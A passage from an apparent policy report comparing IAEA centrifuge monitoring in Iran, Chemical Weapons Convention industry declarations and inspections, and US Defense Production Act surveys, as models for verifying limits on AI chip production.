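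The IAEA had less power over a workshop that Iran had not declared. It had to explain its suspicion and ask for clarification before it could request access. If the two sides reached no arrangement within 14 days, a commission of the deal's participants had up to seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more to carry it out. Those 24 days are probably enough to clear out a small workshop, which may never have held any uranium for inspectors to detect.

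The monitoring also could not force Iran to keep to the limits. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages. It used its declared machines to make parts for centrifuges beyond those the deal allowed, and made some rotor tubes from carbon fibre that the IAEA had not monitored. The agency could report these breaches to its member states, which had to decide how to respond.

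### What a gap in monitoring does to a count

Inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" when they can account for every change in a stock since they last verified it. If cameras and seals have worked without interruption, inspectors can calculate the present stock from the last count and the recorded changes, without searching the country for more.

Suppose inspectors verify that a state has 1,000 rotor tubes, and its only workshop can make up to 100 a month. Then monitoring stops. The workshop might make nothing or run at full capacity, so after one month the state has between 1,000 and 1,100 tubes, assuming it scraps none. In general:

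verified stock ≤ possible stock ≤ verified stock + (maximum monthly production × months without monitoring)

The range widens by 100 tubes each month. It widens faster if the workshop can expand unobserved, as the last column shows for a workshop that doubles its capacity after six months.

| Months without monitoring | Possible stock, capacity unchanged | Possible stock, capacity doubled after month 6 |
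|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000–1,100 | 1,000–1,100 |
| 6 | 1,000–1,600 | 1,000–1,600 |
| 12 | 1,000–2,200 | 1,000–2,800 |

Now suppose the inspectors return after a year and the state shows them 1,500 tubes, saying it made 500 during the gap. That may be true, but the workshop could have made 1,200 without expanding, and the state could have hidden 700 of them. The inspectors cannot rule this out by counting the tubes they are shown. If the cameras go back up that day, the uncertainty stops growing, but the state could still have up to 700 hidden tubes.

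Production logs, purchases of metal and carbon fibre, and the amount of scrap could narrow the range, but the state under suspicion keeps most of these records and has had a year to alter them. Camera recordings are much better evidence. If the cameras had kept running and the state had only withheld the footage, handing over all of it could reduce the range to a single number again.

### Withheld recordings, then no cameras

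Iran at first withheld the recordings. On 15 February 2021 it told the IAEA that it would end the deal's transparency measures, including those on centrifuge components, on 23 February. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, went to Tehran and negotiated a temporary arrangement to keep the monitoring equipment running. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's atomic energy organisation would hand over the data if Iran obtained sanctions relief within three months and erase it otherwise. The two sides kept storing data until June 2022. But Iran had stopped declaring its production and stocks of rotor tubes and bellows in February 2021, and inspectors could no longer verify them.

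The stored footage soon had a gap. In June 2021 an apparent act of sabotage at the Karaj workshop destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there, and Iran removed all four (Euronews, 2021). When inspectors examined the cameras on 4 September, the destroyed one's data storage was missing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. Grossi told the agency's board that month that confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined" (Global Issues, *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme*, 2021). The IAEA (2021) told Iran in writing that it was essential to replace the cameras before production resumed at Karaj.

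Iran did not let inspectors install new cameras until December. The agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. It later acknowledged that it could not recover full continuity of knowledge for rotor tubes and bellows, but it still hoped to compare any future Iranian declaration with the footage it had.

That hope faded after 8 June 2022, when Iran asked the IAEA to remove the monitoring equipment it had installed under the deal. Over the next three days inspectors removed 27 cameras, including those in the centrifuge workshops. About 40 others stayed because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. In a report of 9 June, also titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations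 against its data if the interruption lasted no more than three or four weeks. In the invented example, a gap of that length adds at most about 100 tubes.

The interruption lasted far longer. After 12 weeks, the agency said that even if Iran returned to the deal in full, inspectors would have to apply extra measures, obtain all the relevant Iranian records, and establish whether the footage from 2021 and 2022 was complete and accurate. The September edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) said that "considerable challenges would remain" even after those steps. In late August, the agency had also removed its seals from a flow-forming machine at Iran's request, so it could no longer rule out that the machine was in use.

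In May 2023, the IAEA installed cameras at workshops at one location that made rotor tubes and bellows, Nuclear Engineering International reported, but cameras do little for verification while inspectors cannot see the recordings. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025) still gave February 2021 as the last time the agency had verified centrifuge manufacture. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and concluded that it "will not be able to restore" that continuity.

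### After the attacks of 2025 and 2026

By June 2025, Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges in its three established enrichment plants, compared with the 6,104 the deal allowed at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA knew this because inspectors still visited those plants under the ordinary safeguards agreement. It did not know how many more centrifuges or centrifuge parts Iran had in storage or elsewhere.

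Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the attacks had destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building at the Tehran Research Center, where Iran made and tested advanced rotors. Images of a damaged roof do not show how many rotor tubes or machines were inside, so the attacks also made it less certain how few centrifuges Iran might have left. If the state in the example had suffered a similar attack after 12 months, its stock could be anywhere from zero to 2,200.

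In 2022 inspectors left the cameras and their recordings under seal at the sites where they had used them, including the Tehran Research Center and two workshops at Isfahan. If the recordings were still there in 2025, the attacks may also have destroyed some of them. A future agreement could reduce this risk by keeping a copy outside Iran, encrypted so that neither side could open it alone.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. It agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, then declared the agreement terminated in November. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the Karaj site was among those hit, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group. The institute also notes that the IAEA does not report what it observes about the state of known centrifuge workshops.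 In June 2026, the IAEA said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could provide no information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory or on whether Iran had stopped making centrifuges.

Without a verified inventory of Iran's centrifuges, the IAEA cannot estimate how many Iran had available for an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA has not reported that Iran installed any centrifuges there.

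The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. By mid-November, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, and Grossi was proposing "incremental steps" towards wider access, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November.

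### A handful of workshops in one country

Iran accepted this monitoring as part of a deal over sanctions and ended it after the deal failed. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol on the same day in February 2021, so when the IAEA lost the detailed inventory, it could not fall back on the Protocol's annual description of each workshop. A company that has to report under its own country's law, by contrast, cannot suspend that law when a foreign government breaks a promise.

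If a state switches off a monitoring camera for a year, it cannot recreate the missing footage, whereas it can still file a missed annual declaration late, though unchecked figures may be of limited value. Any agreement that relies on continuous monitoring therefore needs rules for what happens to the equipment during a dispute. Iran's arrangement of February 2021 is a useful precedent because, for over a year, it kept open the possibility of reconstructing at least part of the record.

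The monitoring was also small in scale. It covered a few workshops that made parts for one country's centrifuges, and in early 2021 the IAEA put the cost of all its work in Iran under the deal and the Additional Protocol at €9.2 million a year. Gaps in monitoring would matter much sooner in chipmaking, because the hypothetical fab described earlier can make 168,000 accelerators a month. One unmonitored month could leave enough chips unaccounted for to fill 16 data centres of 10,000 chips each.

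However, Iran made centrifuges for its own plants, so there were no foreign customers' delivery records to compare with its figures. A commercial foundry buys equipment from abroad and sells to other companies. After a gap in monitoring, inspectors might be able to reconstruct much of its output from its suppliers' and customers' records, if those companies were willing to share them and had not colluded with the foundry.

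## Chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies reporting duties to a whole commercial industry, unlike the monitoring of Iran's workshops. It bans chemical weapons, but companies may still make the many ingredients that also go into plastics, dyes and pesticides if governments report on the plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, receives the reports and inspects the sites. It counted 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 countries in its report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

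The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not members in September 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

### Nameplate and design capacity

The Convention defines production capacity, whereas the Additional Protocol leaves "scale of operations" undefined. Article II, as published by the OPCW, describes production capacity as the "annual quantitative potential for manufacturing a specific chemical" with the process the plant uses or, if it is not yet running, the process planned for it. The figure must equal the plant's nameplate capacity, which is its output in one or more test runs under conditions optimised for maximum quantity. If no nameplate figure is available, the figure must equal the design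 capacity, which is the corresponding output calculated in theory.

A hypothetical plant has a reactor that is expected to make a two-tonne batch every 16 hours. Its engineers assume 8,000 working hours a year, which gives 500 batches and a design capacity of 1,000 tonnes. In a test run, the plant makes 21 tonnes in 150 hours, or 0.14 tonnes an hour. At that rate it would make 1,120 tonnes in 8,000 hours, so 1,120 tonnes becomes the nameplate capacity and replaces the design figure. If the plant makes 300 tonnes that year, its utilisation is about 27 percent.

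The definition does not fix the number of working hours. A company that assumed its reactor ran for all 8,760 hours of the year would get 1,226 tonnes from the same test, almost 10 percent more. The definition also applies to only one chemical at a time. If the reactor could instead make 800 tonnes of another product, both capacities would be correct, but the company could not add them together. Fabs that can move tools between two chipmaking processes have the same problem.

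### Four tiers of plant

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, including the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some legitimate uses but small markets, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons ingredients.

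The thresholds are in the Verification Annex, which is part of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the full treaty text.

| Tier | A site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Production figure for the site | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; any amount at a state's main permitted facility | Any declared facility | Exact | Limited by reactor size at the main facility |
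| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Exact | Declared for each chemical |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Range | Not declared |
| Other facilities | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | Range | Not declared |

The treaty limits equipment as well as output for Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. At its main facility, no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and vessels larger than five litres may have a combined volume of no more than 500 litres. An inspector can check the vessel limits by looking at the vessels, without relying on a production log.

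The ranges for Schedule 3 chemicals are 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. A competitor learns little from them, because a phosgene plant could raise its output from 1,100 to 9,900 tonnes and stay in the same range. They are also too wide to be of much use for adding up an industry's production. Ten plants in the third range could be making anything from 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes between them, which would be far too vague for a limit on AI chips.

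However, each government must also declare exact national totals for every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. The OPCW therefore learns exactly how much phosgene a country made but only roughly how much each plant made. Reporting plant output as a range protects companies well in a country with twenty producers, but if there is only one, the national total is that company's exact output. Advanced chipmaking looks much more like the single-producer case.

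All members must submit their declarations on the past year within 90 days of its end, normally by 31 March. Forecasts for Schedule 1 facilities are due 90 days before the year begins, and those for Schedule 2 and 3 sites are due 60 days before. For 2026 these dates were 2 October and 1 November 2025, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Members do not have to submit forecasts for the other facilities. If a Schedule 2 or 3 site plans additional activity after the forecast is filed, its government must declare it at least five days before the activity begins. A reporting system for a fast-growing industry would probably need a similar rule.

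### From a production log to an inspection

Suppose the hypothetical plant is in the United States and makes thiodiglycol. Its 300 tonnes are far above both Schedule 2 thresholds, so the company has to report its exact production, its capacity, how much it consumed, imported and exported, and what the chemical was for. It must file by 28 February with BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that also collects the American nuclear forms.

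American rules separate "declarations" from "reports". When a plant files a declaration, BIS sends the plant's details to the OPCW. Smaller plants and trading companies that only have to disclose imports and exports file a report, and their individual details stay in the United States. BIS uses both kinds of form to calculate national totals, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. The American declaration on Schedule 2 plants for 2024 reached The Hague on 28 March 2025, three days before the deadline.

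The OPCW's staff then decide which sites to visit. For Schedule 2, they weigh the risk posed by the chemical and the plant. For the two lower tiers, they select sites partly at random, and they count a site with several kinds of declarable plant as inspected once they have visited it for one of them. The thiodiglycol plant would get at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors could stay for up to 96 hours. A site in one of the lower tiers gets five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours.

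At the plant, inspectors start with a briefing and a tour. They then compare the company's records and equipment with its declaration. They can also check whether the quantities balance:

opening stock + production − consumption − sales = closing stock

If a plant started the year with 40 tonnes of a chemical, made 300, used 180 and sold 130, it should have 30 tonnes left. If the tanks hold only 25, the company has to explain the missing five. The OPCW could not do this calculation from the annual declaration, because the declaration does not include the plant's stocks or its domestic sales.

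Inspectors at a Schedule 2 site have to check that the declared quantities are consistent and that nobody has diverted the chemical. At the lower tiers, they mainly aim to confirm that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, and they see records only if they and the host government agree that seeing them would help. Inspectors rarely take samples for chemical analysis at any tier, and did so in six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

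At the end of an inspection, the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the company and its government. The government can comment on the final report before it goes to the OPCW's director-general. The UK government's guide for British companies (2016) includes a template of the preliminary findings document and separate advice for each tier on how to prepare for an inspection.

### How many sites inspectors reach

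The chance of an inspection varies greatly by tier. The last column below shows the number of sites open to inspection divided by the number of inspections in 2024.

| Tier | Declarable facilities, end of 2024 | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Years to visit each once at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
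| Other facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. In March 2026, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called for a return to 241. Even that would leave about 21 years between visits on average, so a phosgene plant might be inspected only once in a generation, which is a weak deterrent by itself. The OPCW's focus on Schedule 1 and 2 plants still seems sensible, because those plants are few and closest to weapons.

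Governments often file their declarations of past activities late. For activities in 2024, 101 states had filed by the end of March 2026, but only 76 of them had met the deadline a year earlier. Belgium was one day late, and Kuwait, which filed on 30 March 2026, was almost a year late. For activities in 2025, 72 states filed on time, including six that filed to say they had nothing to declare. States are late less often with forecasts. Three of the 24 states with Schedule 1 forecasts for 2026 missed the deadline, as did two of the 41 that filed for Schedules 2 and 3.

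Filing a few days late hardly affects an annual check on chemical plants. Longer delays matter more, because the OPCW cannot compare one country's exports with another's imports until both have filed.

### Exports that do not match imports

Each government declares how much of every Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it exported to and imported from each other country, so the OPCW can compare the exporter's figures with the importer's. The declarations for 2023 contained 1,613 transfers between members, of which 807 were large enough for the OPCW to check for discrepancies. Discrepancies appeared in 567 of those (70 percent) and involved 89 countries.

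OPCW (2017) reviewed the explanations that governments gave for mismatches in 2015 and found that the most common causes were differences in how countries apply the members' joint decisions on reporting. For example, countries differ in the minimum quantities they use. Britain sets no minimum for its national totals on Schedules 2 and 3, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), so British companies' small shipments count towards the total.

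Suppose a company in one country sells ten tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to each of four companies in another. The exporting country counts every shipment and declares 40 tonnes. The importing country requires reports only from companies that import more than 30 tonnes, so it declares none. The OPCW then sees a 40-tonne difference between the two declarations, even though both governments followed their own rules.

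Differences can also arise without disagreement over rules. If a ship leaves in December and docks in January, the exporting country counts the shipment in one year and the importing country counts it in the next. A customs office might record the full weight of a mixture while the factory that sold it counts only the listed chemical. Or an importer might not know that the law requires a report.

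The members have adopted common guidelines on reporting trade to reduce these differences, and the OPCW now provides a form for governments to identify the cause of a mismatch. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, still described the discrepancies as an obstacle to tracking the trade. There are hundreds of mismatches a year, so any one of them is weak evidence that someone has diverted a chemical, and a real diversion could easily go unnoticed.

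Governments' declarations of Schedule 1 trade agree more closely. The exporting and importing governments must both notify the OPCW before each shipment, and in 2023 both declared 28 of the 29 transfers. Agreement is much easier because there are so few shipments and because the two governments report on the same shipment rather than a year's total. A system for AI accelerators could use reports of individual shipments by serial number, which would avoid the problem of mixtures and make year-end differences easy to resolve.

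### Trade secrets and warrants

American companies worried about liability, the cost of complying, and losing trade secrets, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. A competitor could learn a lot from a plant's capacity, customers or choice of raw materials.

The treaty requires the OPCW to request only the minimum information it needs and to restrict access to anything confidential. The organisation's annual reports still refer to one country that declared chemical weapons as only "a State Party", at that country's request. If an OPCW employee leaks a company's secrets, the director-general can discipline the employee and lift their immunity from prosecution. But the treaty exempts the organisation from liability, so the company cannot claim compensation from it.

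Congress added its own protections in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Confidential business information that the government obtains under the treaty is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and an official who wilfully discloses it can go to prison for up to five years. The government may still publish such information if it decides this is in the national interest. An executive order in the U.S. Code gives that decision to the national authority, the office responsible for the treaty, in coordination with other agencies. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* also lets an American firm sue a foreign company for damages in an American court if the company obtains and uses the firm's property through an inspector's wrongdoing.

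The reporting duty applies to anyone whose activities exceed the thresholds, including universities and companies with no government contracts. The Act set a maximum civil penalty of $5,000 for each failure to report or keep records and $25,000 for each violation involving obstruction of an inspection. These amounts have since been adjusted for inflation. Someone who knowingly breaks either rule can also face a criminal fine and up to a year in prison. The civil penalties are small for a large chemical company and would be trivial for a chipmaker, though BIS surveys chipmakers under different laws.

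An inspection can go ahead without a warrant if the plant's owner or operator consents. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 6725. Warrants*, the government must first ask for that consent, and the company may refuse without giving a reason. If it refuses, the next step depends on why the OPCW wants to visit.

For a routine inspection, the government then needs an administrative warrant. It must give the judge an affidavit showing, among other things, that the treaty is in force for the United States. It must also hand over what the OPCW has provided about how it chose the site. It does not have to show that the company has probably done anything wrong. If the affidavit meets the conditions, the U.S. Code requires the judge to issue the warrant promptly.

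Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory if it suspects a violation. If an American company refuses consent, the US government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, the standard police must meet to search a house. A foreign government's suspicion might not meet that standard, particularly if it rests on intelligence that that government will not share with an American judge.

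The Act also lets the president refuse any inspection that he or she determines may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exception. It requires a country to accept a challenge inspection unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it. If other countries passed similar laws, the OPCW could lose access in the cases where it had the most reason to inspect.

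### Why the chemical industry accepted inspections

Chemical companies helped to design these rules. In September 1989, while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the treaty, Australia brought government officials and industry representatives together in Canberra, and the companies publicly supported a ban. Before negotiators settled the text, governments also worked with companies on trial inspections at operating plants, which let negotiators find out how much an inspector could check without seeing a company's secrets.

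By the time the US Senate voted on ratification in April 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, was lobbying in favour. It had a strong commercial reason to do so, because the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it. Members may no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with those countries. The association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

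Reputation probably mattered too. Western companies had supplied chemicals and equipment to Iraq's chemical weapons programme in the 1980s, and an inspection system gave honest producers a way to set themselves apart. The duties were also fairly light for most of them. A company making unlisted chemicals had to name its site, describe its main activities and state which range its production fell within. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt from these duties.

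It is hard to know how much each reason mattered. The trade restrictions give the clearest financial motive, but they could not have been decisive in 1989, when nobody knew whether enough countries would join to make them costly. The industry accepted scrutiny of its ordinary business, but the treaty did not limit how much of a Schedule 3 chemical a company could sell. Companies facing a limit on their best-selling product would have far more to lose.

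### Honest mistakes and hidden plants

A common objection to self-declared data is that a company making weapons would not report it, and the results of routine inspections are weak evidence against this. In 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in their 200 visits. They found issues that needed further attention in 11 visits and recommended adding information to the declaration in 108. Three visits were to plants that were on the inspection list only because of errors in their declarations.

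So more than half of the visits led to a request for fuller information, which suggests that unchecked declarations contain many gaps. None of these figures is evidence of cheating. But inspectors choose from a list of declared sites, so no number of routine inspections would take them to an undeclared plant. Routine inspections therefore provide almost no evidence about whether such plants exist.

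Challenge inspections are meant to fill this gap, but no member had requested one by October 2025, after 28 years and 4,891 routine industry inspections. A request amounts to a public accusation, and a government that sends inspectors to the wrong building may look foolish or malicious.

The best-documented case of concealment involves the Syrian government, not a company. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified that the declared arsenal was destroyed, but it never accepted that the declaration was complete. From 2014, a special team checked the declaration against samples, documents and interviews, and identified 26 unresolved issues. Under this pressure, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and activities involving six more chemical agents.

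This is some evidence against the objection, because Syria's false declaration committed it to specific claims that the team could test and return to with questions. But the process did not uncover the whole programme before the government that ran it fell in December 2024, and the OPCW gained much wider access only afterwards. More than 100 locations may have been involved, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), and 19 of the 26 issues remained open. By then inspectors had visited 20 locations, at least two of which Syria may have to declare.

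Even with a cooperative government, evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive. In August 2025, experts from Syria's former chemical weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the OPCW's visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

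## Compulsory industry surveys in the United States

American chemical companies report to the OPCW under a law Congress passed to carry out the treaty. No such treaty covers AI chips, but section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the US government a general power to make companies disclose what they can produce. Congress passed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct parts of industry for national defence. BIS has used section 705 to study industries including circuit boards and rocket engines. It could also ask Micron how many wafers it started for HBM last quarter, or Nvidia how many accelerators it received.

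The power to compel survey responses works well against American companies but poorly against the Taiwanese and Korean companies that make most AI hardware. As of early December 2026, it was due to expire within days.

### Who has to answer

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person" when the president judges it necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). A "person" can be a company or a university, with or without a government contract. The president may demand reports, require record-keeping, take sworn testimony and inspect premises. The section also expressly covers studies of whether American industry could support the national defence, and BIS bases its surveys on that provision.

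A 2012 executive order delegates this power to the Commerce Department, and BIS's rules for using it are in Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Before sending a survey, BIS must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency also normally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies, and the approval lasts no more than three years. The rules presume that a survey of a whole industry reaches at least ten companies, even though fewer than ten design most of the world's AI chips.

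BIS then sends each company a form and a deadline. Part 702 requires a complete answer, though a company can ask for an exemption if, for example, it has no physical presence in the United States or no connection to the products the survey covers.

If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. A company that defied the court would be in contempt, and the judge could fine it every day until it complied. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A general sentencing law appears to raise the maximum fine for a company to $200,000. The criminal fine alone would not deter a large chipmaker, since TSMC took in about $10,000 every two seconds in the second quarter of 2026. Contempt and the risk of prison for an executive are more serious. Knowingly lying to a federal agency carries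 a heavier penalty than not answering, with up to five years in prison.

### Secrets and customer contracts

A company that answers can ask BIS to keep its figures confidential. BIS may then disclose them only if it determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

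BIS therefore publishes totals and averages. That works in an industry with hundreds of firms, but Micron is the only American company that makes HBM in quantity, so a national total would be Micron's figure. BIS could collect the number and use it inside the government but probably could not publish it.

If an agreement limited AI hardware, other countries would want to see the American figures, but Section 705 makes no provision for sending them to an international body. Congress wrote separate rules for the information that goes to the OPCW, and it would probably have to do so again for chips.

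Chipmakers also promise their customers confidentiality, and a foundry's contract may forbid it to disclose how many wafers a customer has ordered. Section 707 of the Act protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with a rule or order under the Act. A foundry that volunteered the same data could not rely on this protection if the customer sued, so a company that is willing to cooperate may prefer a compulsory demand to a voluntary request.

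### An extension to 11 December 2026

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The powers lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived them in November until 30 January 2026, and later extended them to 30 September.

The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would renew the Defense Production Act's powers until 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one. Congress instead used a temporary spending law to extend the powers from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

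Section 705 was therefore still in force at the start of December. On 30 November, CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another temporary spending law looked inevitable and that the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March. Congress had not passed one by 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). A new spending law would keep section 705 in force only if it also renewed the DPA, as September's did. The annual defence policy bill, also pending, could renew the Act too, and Congress used the 2018 version to extend it until 2025. H.R. 7688 will expire on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress takes over, unless it becomes law first.

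A lasting repeal of the Act seems unlikely, and short gaps in its authority are a more realistic danger. Administrations of both parties have used the Act, and the Trump administration has relied on it for minerals and energy. It has found under the Act, for example, that petroleum production, refining and logistics are essential to national defence, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

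It is unclear whether section 705 remains in force if the Defense Production Act lapses. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include section 705 among the four provisions that never expire. However, section 705 gives the president the power to collect information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. BIS could argue that this lets it keep asking questions during a lapse. A company could reply that the two-year allowance expired with the rest of section 705. Until a court decides, a company that wanted to delay would have a plausible legal reason.

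H.R. 7688 would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer a survey to $100,000, which is about 20 seconds of TSMC's sales. The fine for leaking confidential answers would rise to the same level. The bill would also bar the president from using the survey power to collect sensitive personal data, and it would set up a subcommittee on emerging technology whose subjects would include AI and semiconductors. None of the changes that the Congressional Research Service describes would require regular reports from chipmakers.

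Two of the DPA's four permanent provisions are section 707, which protects companies that comply, and section 708, which lets the government organise voluntary agreements with industry. Competitors that exchange capacity figures risk breaking antitrust law, and section 708 gives them a defence. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950, as amended to 2023) requires officials first to find a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The attorney general and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, or their delegates, attend the meetings at which companies draw up the agreement. It can take effect only if the attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive method would do, and it expires after five years unless officials renew it. The government used the DPA during the pandemic to coordinate information sharing among medical suppliers. Chipmakers could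 pool data on packaging capacity in the same way, though any of them could decline.

### The 2021 request to chip companies

The government first sought figures from the chip industry through a voluntary request. In September 2021, with car factories idle for lack of chips, the Commerce Department published a list of questions and gave companies 45 days to reply. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said publicly that she had other ways of getting the data and would use them if companies left her no choice.

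The questions for chipmakers covered much of what a declaration of capacity would need:

- which manufacturing processes and types of chip the company could supply
- annual sales of each kind of chip from 2019 to 2021, by expected use
- which products had the largest backlog, and where the company made and packaged them
- the three largest customers for each product, and each one's share of sales
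- lead times and days of inventory, compared with normal
- whether the company had spare capacity, and what kept it from filling more orders
- how it divided scarce supply among customers

Buyers of chips received a separate list about their own stocks and shortages.

The question about customers was the most contentious. TSMC said it would not reveal sensitive information, especially about customers, and Taiwan's economy ministry said it would support Taiwanese companies against unreasonable requests. South Korea's trade minister complained to his American counterpart that the questions were too broad and touched on trade secrets. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix still replied by the November deadline. TSMC said its answer contained no data on specific customers, and the two Korean companies reportedly left out such details too.

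In January 2022, the Commerce Department published a summary of more than 150 responses, including ones from nearly every major chipmaker. Buyers' median stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. Median demand in 2021 was 17 percent higher than in 2019, and fabs were running at more than 90 percent of capacity. Companies named a lack of fab capacity as the main bottleneck, particularly for older types of chip.

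These results were useful to a government worried about a shortage, which did not need to know which customers had ordered which products. The missing answers would matter much more for AI hardware, because without a breakdown by customer or product, the government cannot tell how much of TSMC's output is for AI.

Raimondo never had to carry out her threat, so the episode gives no evidence about whether a court would have made TSMC hand over records from Taiwan.

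### The survey of mature-node chips

Mature-node chips are made with older manufacturing processes, usually 28 nanometres or larger. They control car brakes, medical devices and much military equipment. China was building many new fabs for them, and American officials feared that subsidised exports would drive other producers out of the market. In January 2024 BIS began a survey of how companies in important American industries obtained these chips and how much they relied on Chinese ones.

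BIS published its findings that December. Two-thirds of the products in the survey contained chips from Chinese fabs. About half of the companies, including some very large ones, could not tell whether their products did.

Legal compulsion could not have helped with the second group, because Section 705 can force a company to search its records or hand them over but cannot make it supply information it never had. A car company, for example, may buy a finished electronic module from a supplier that bought the chips from a distributor, and nobody along the way may have recorded which fab made them.

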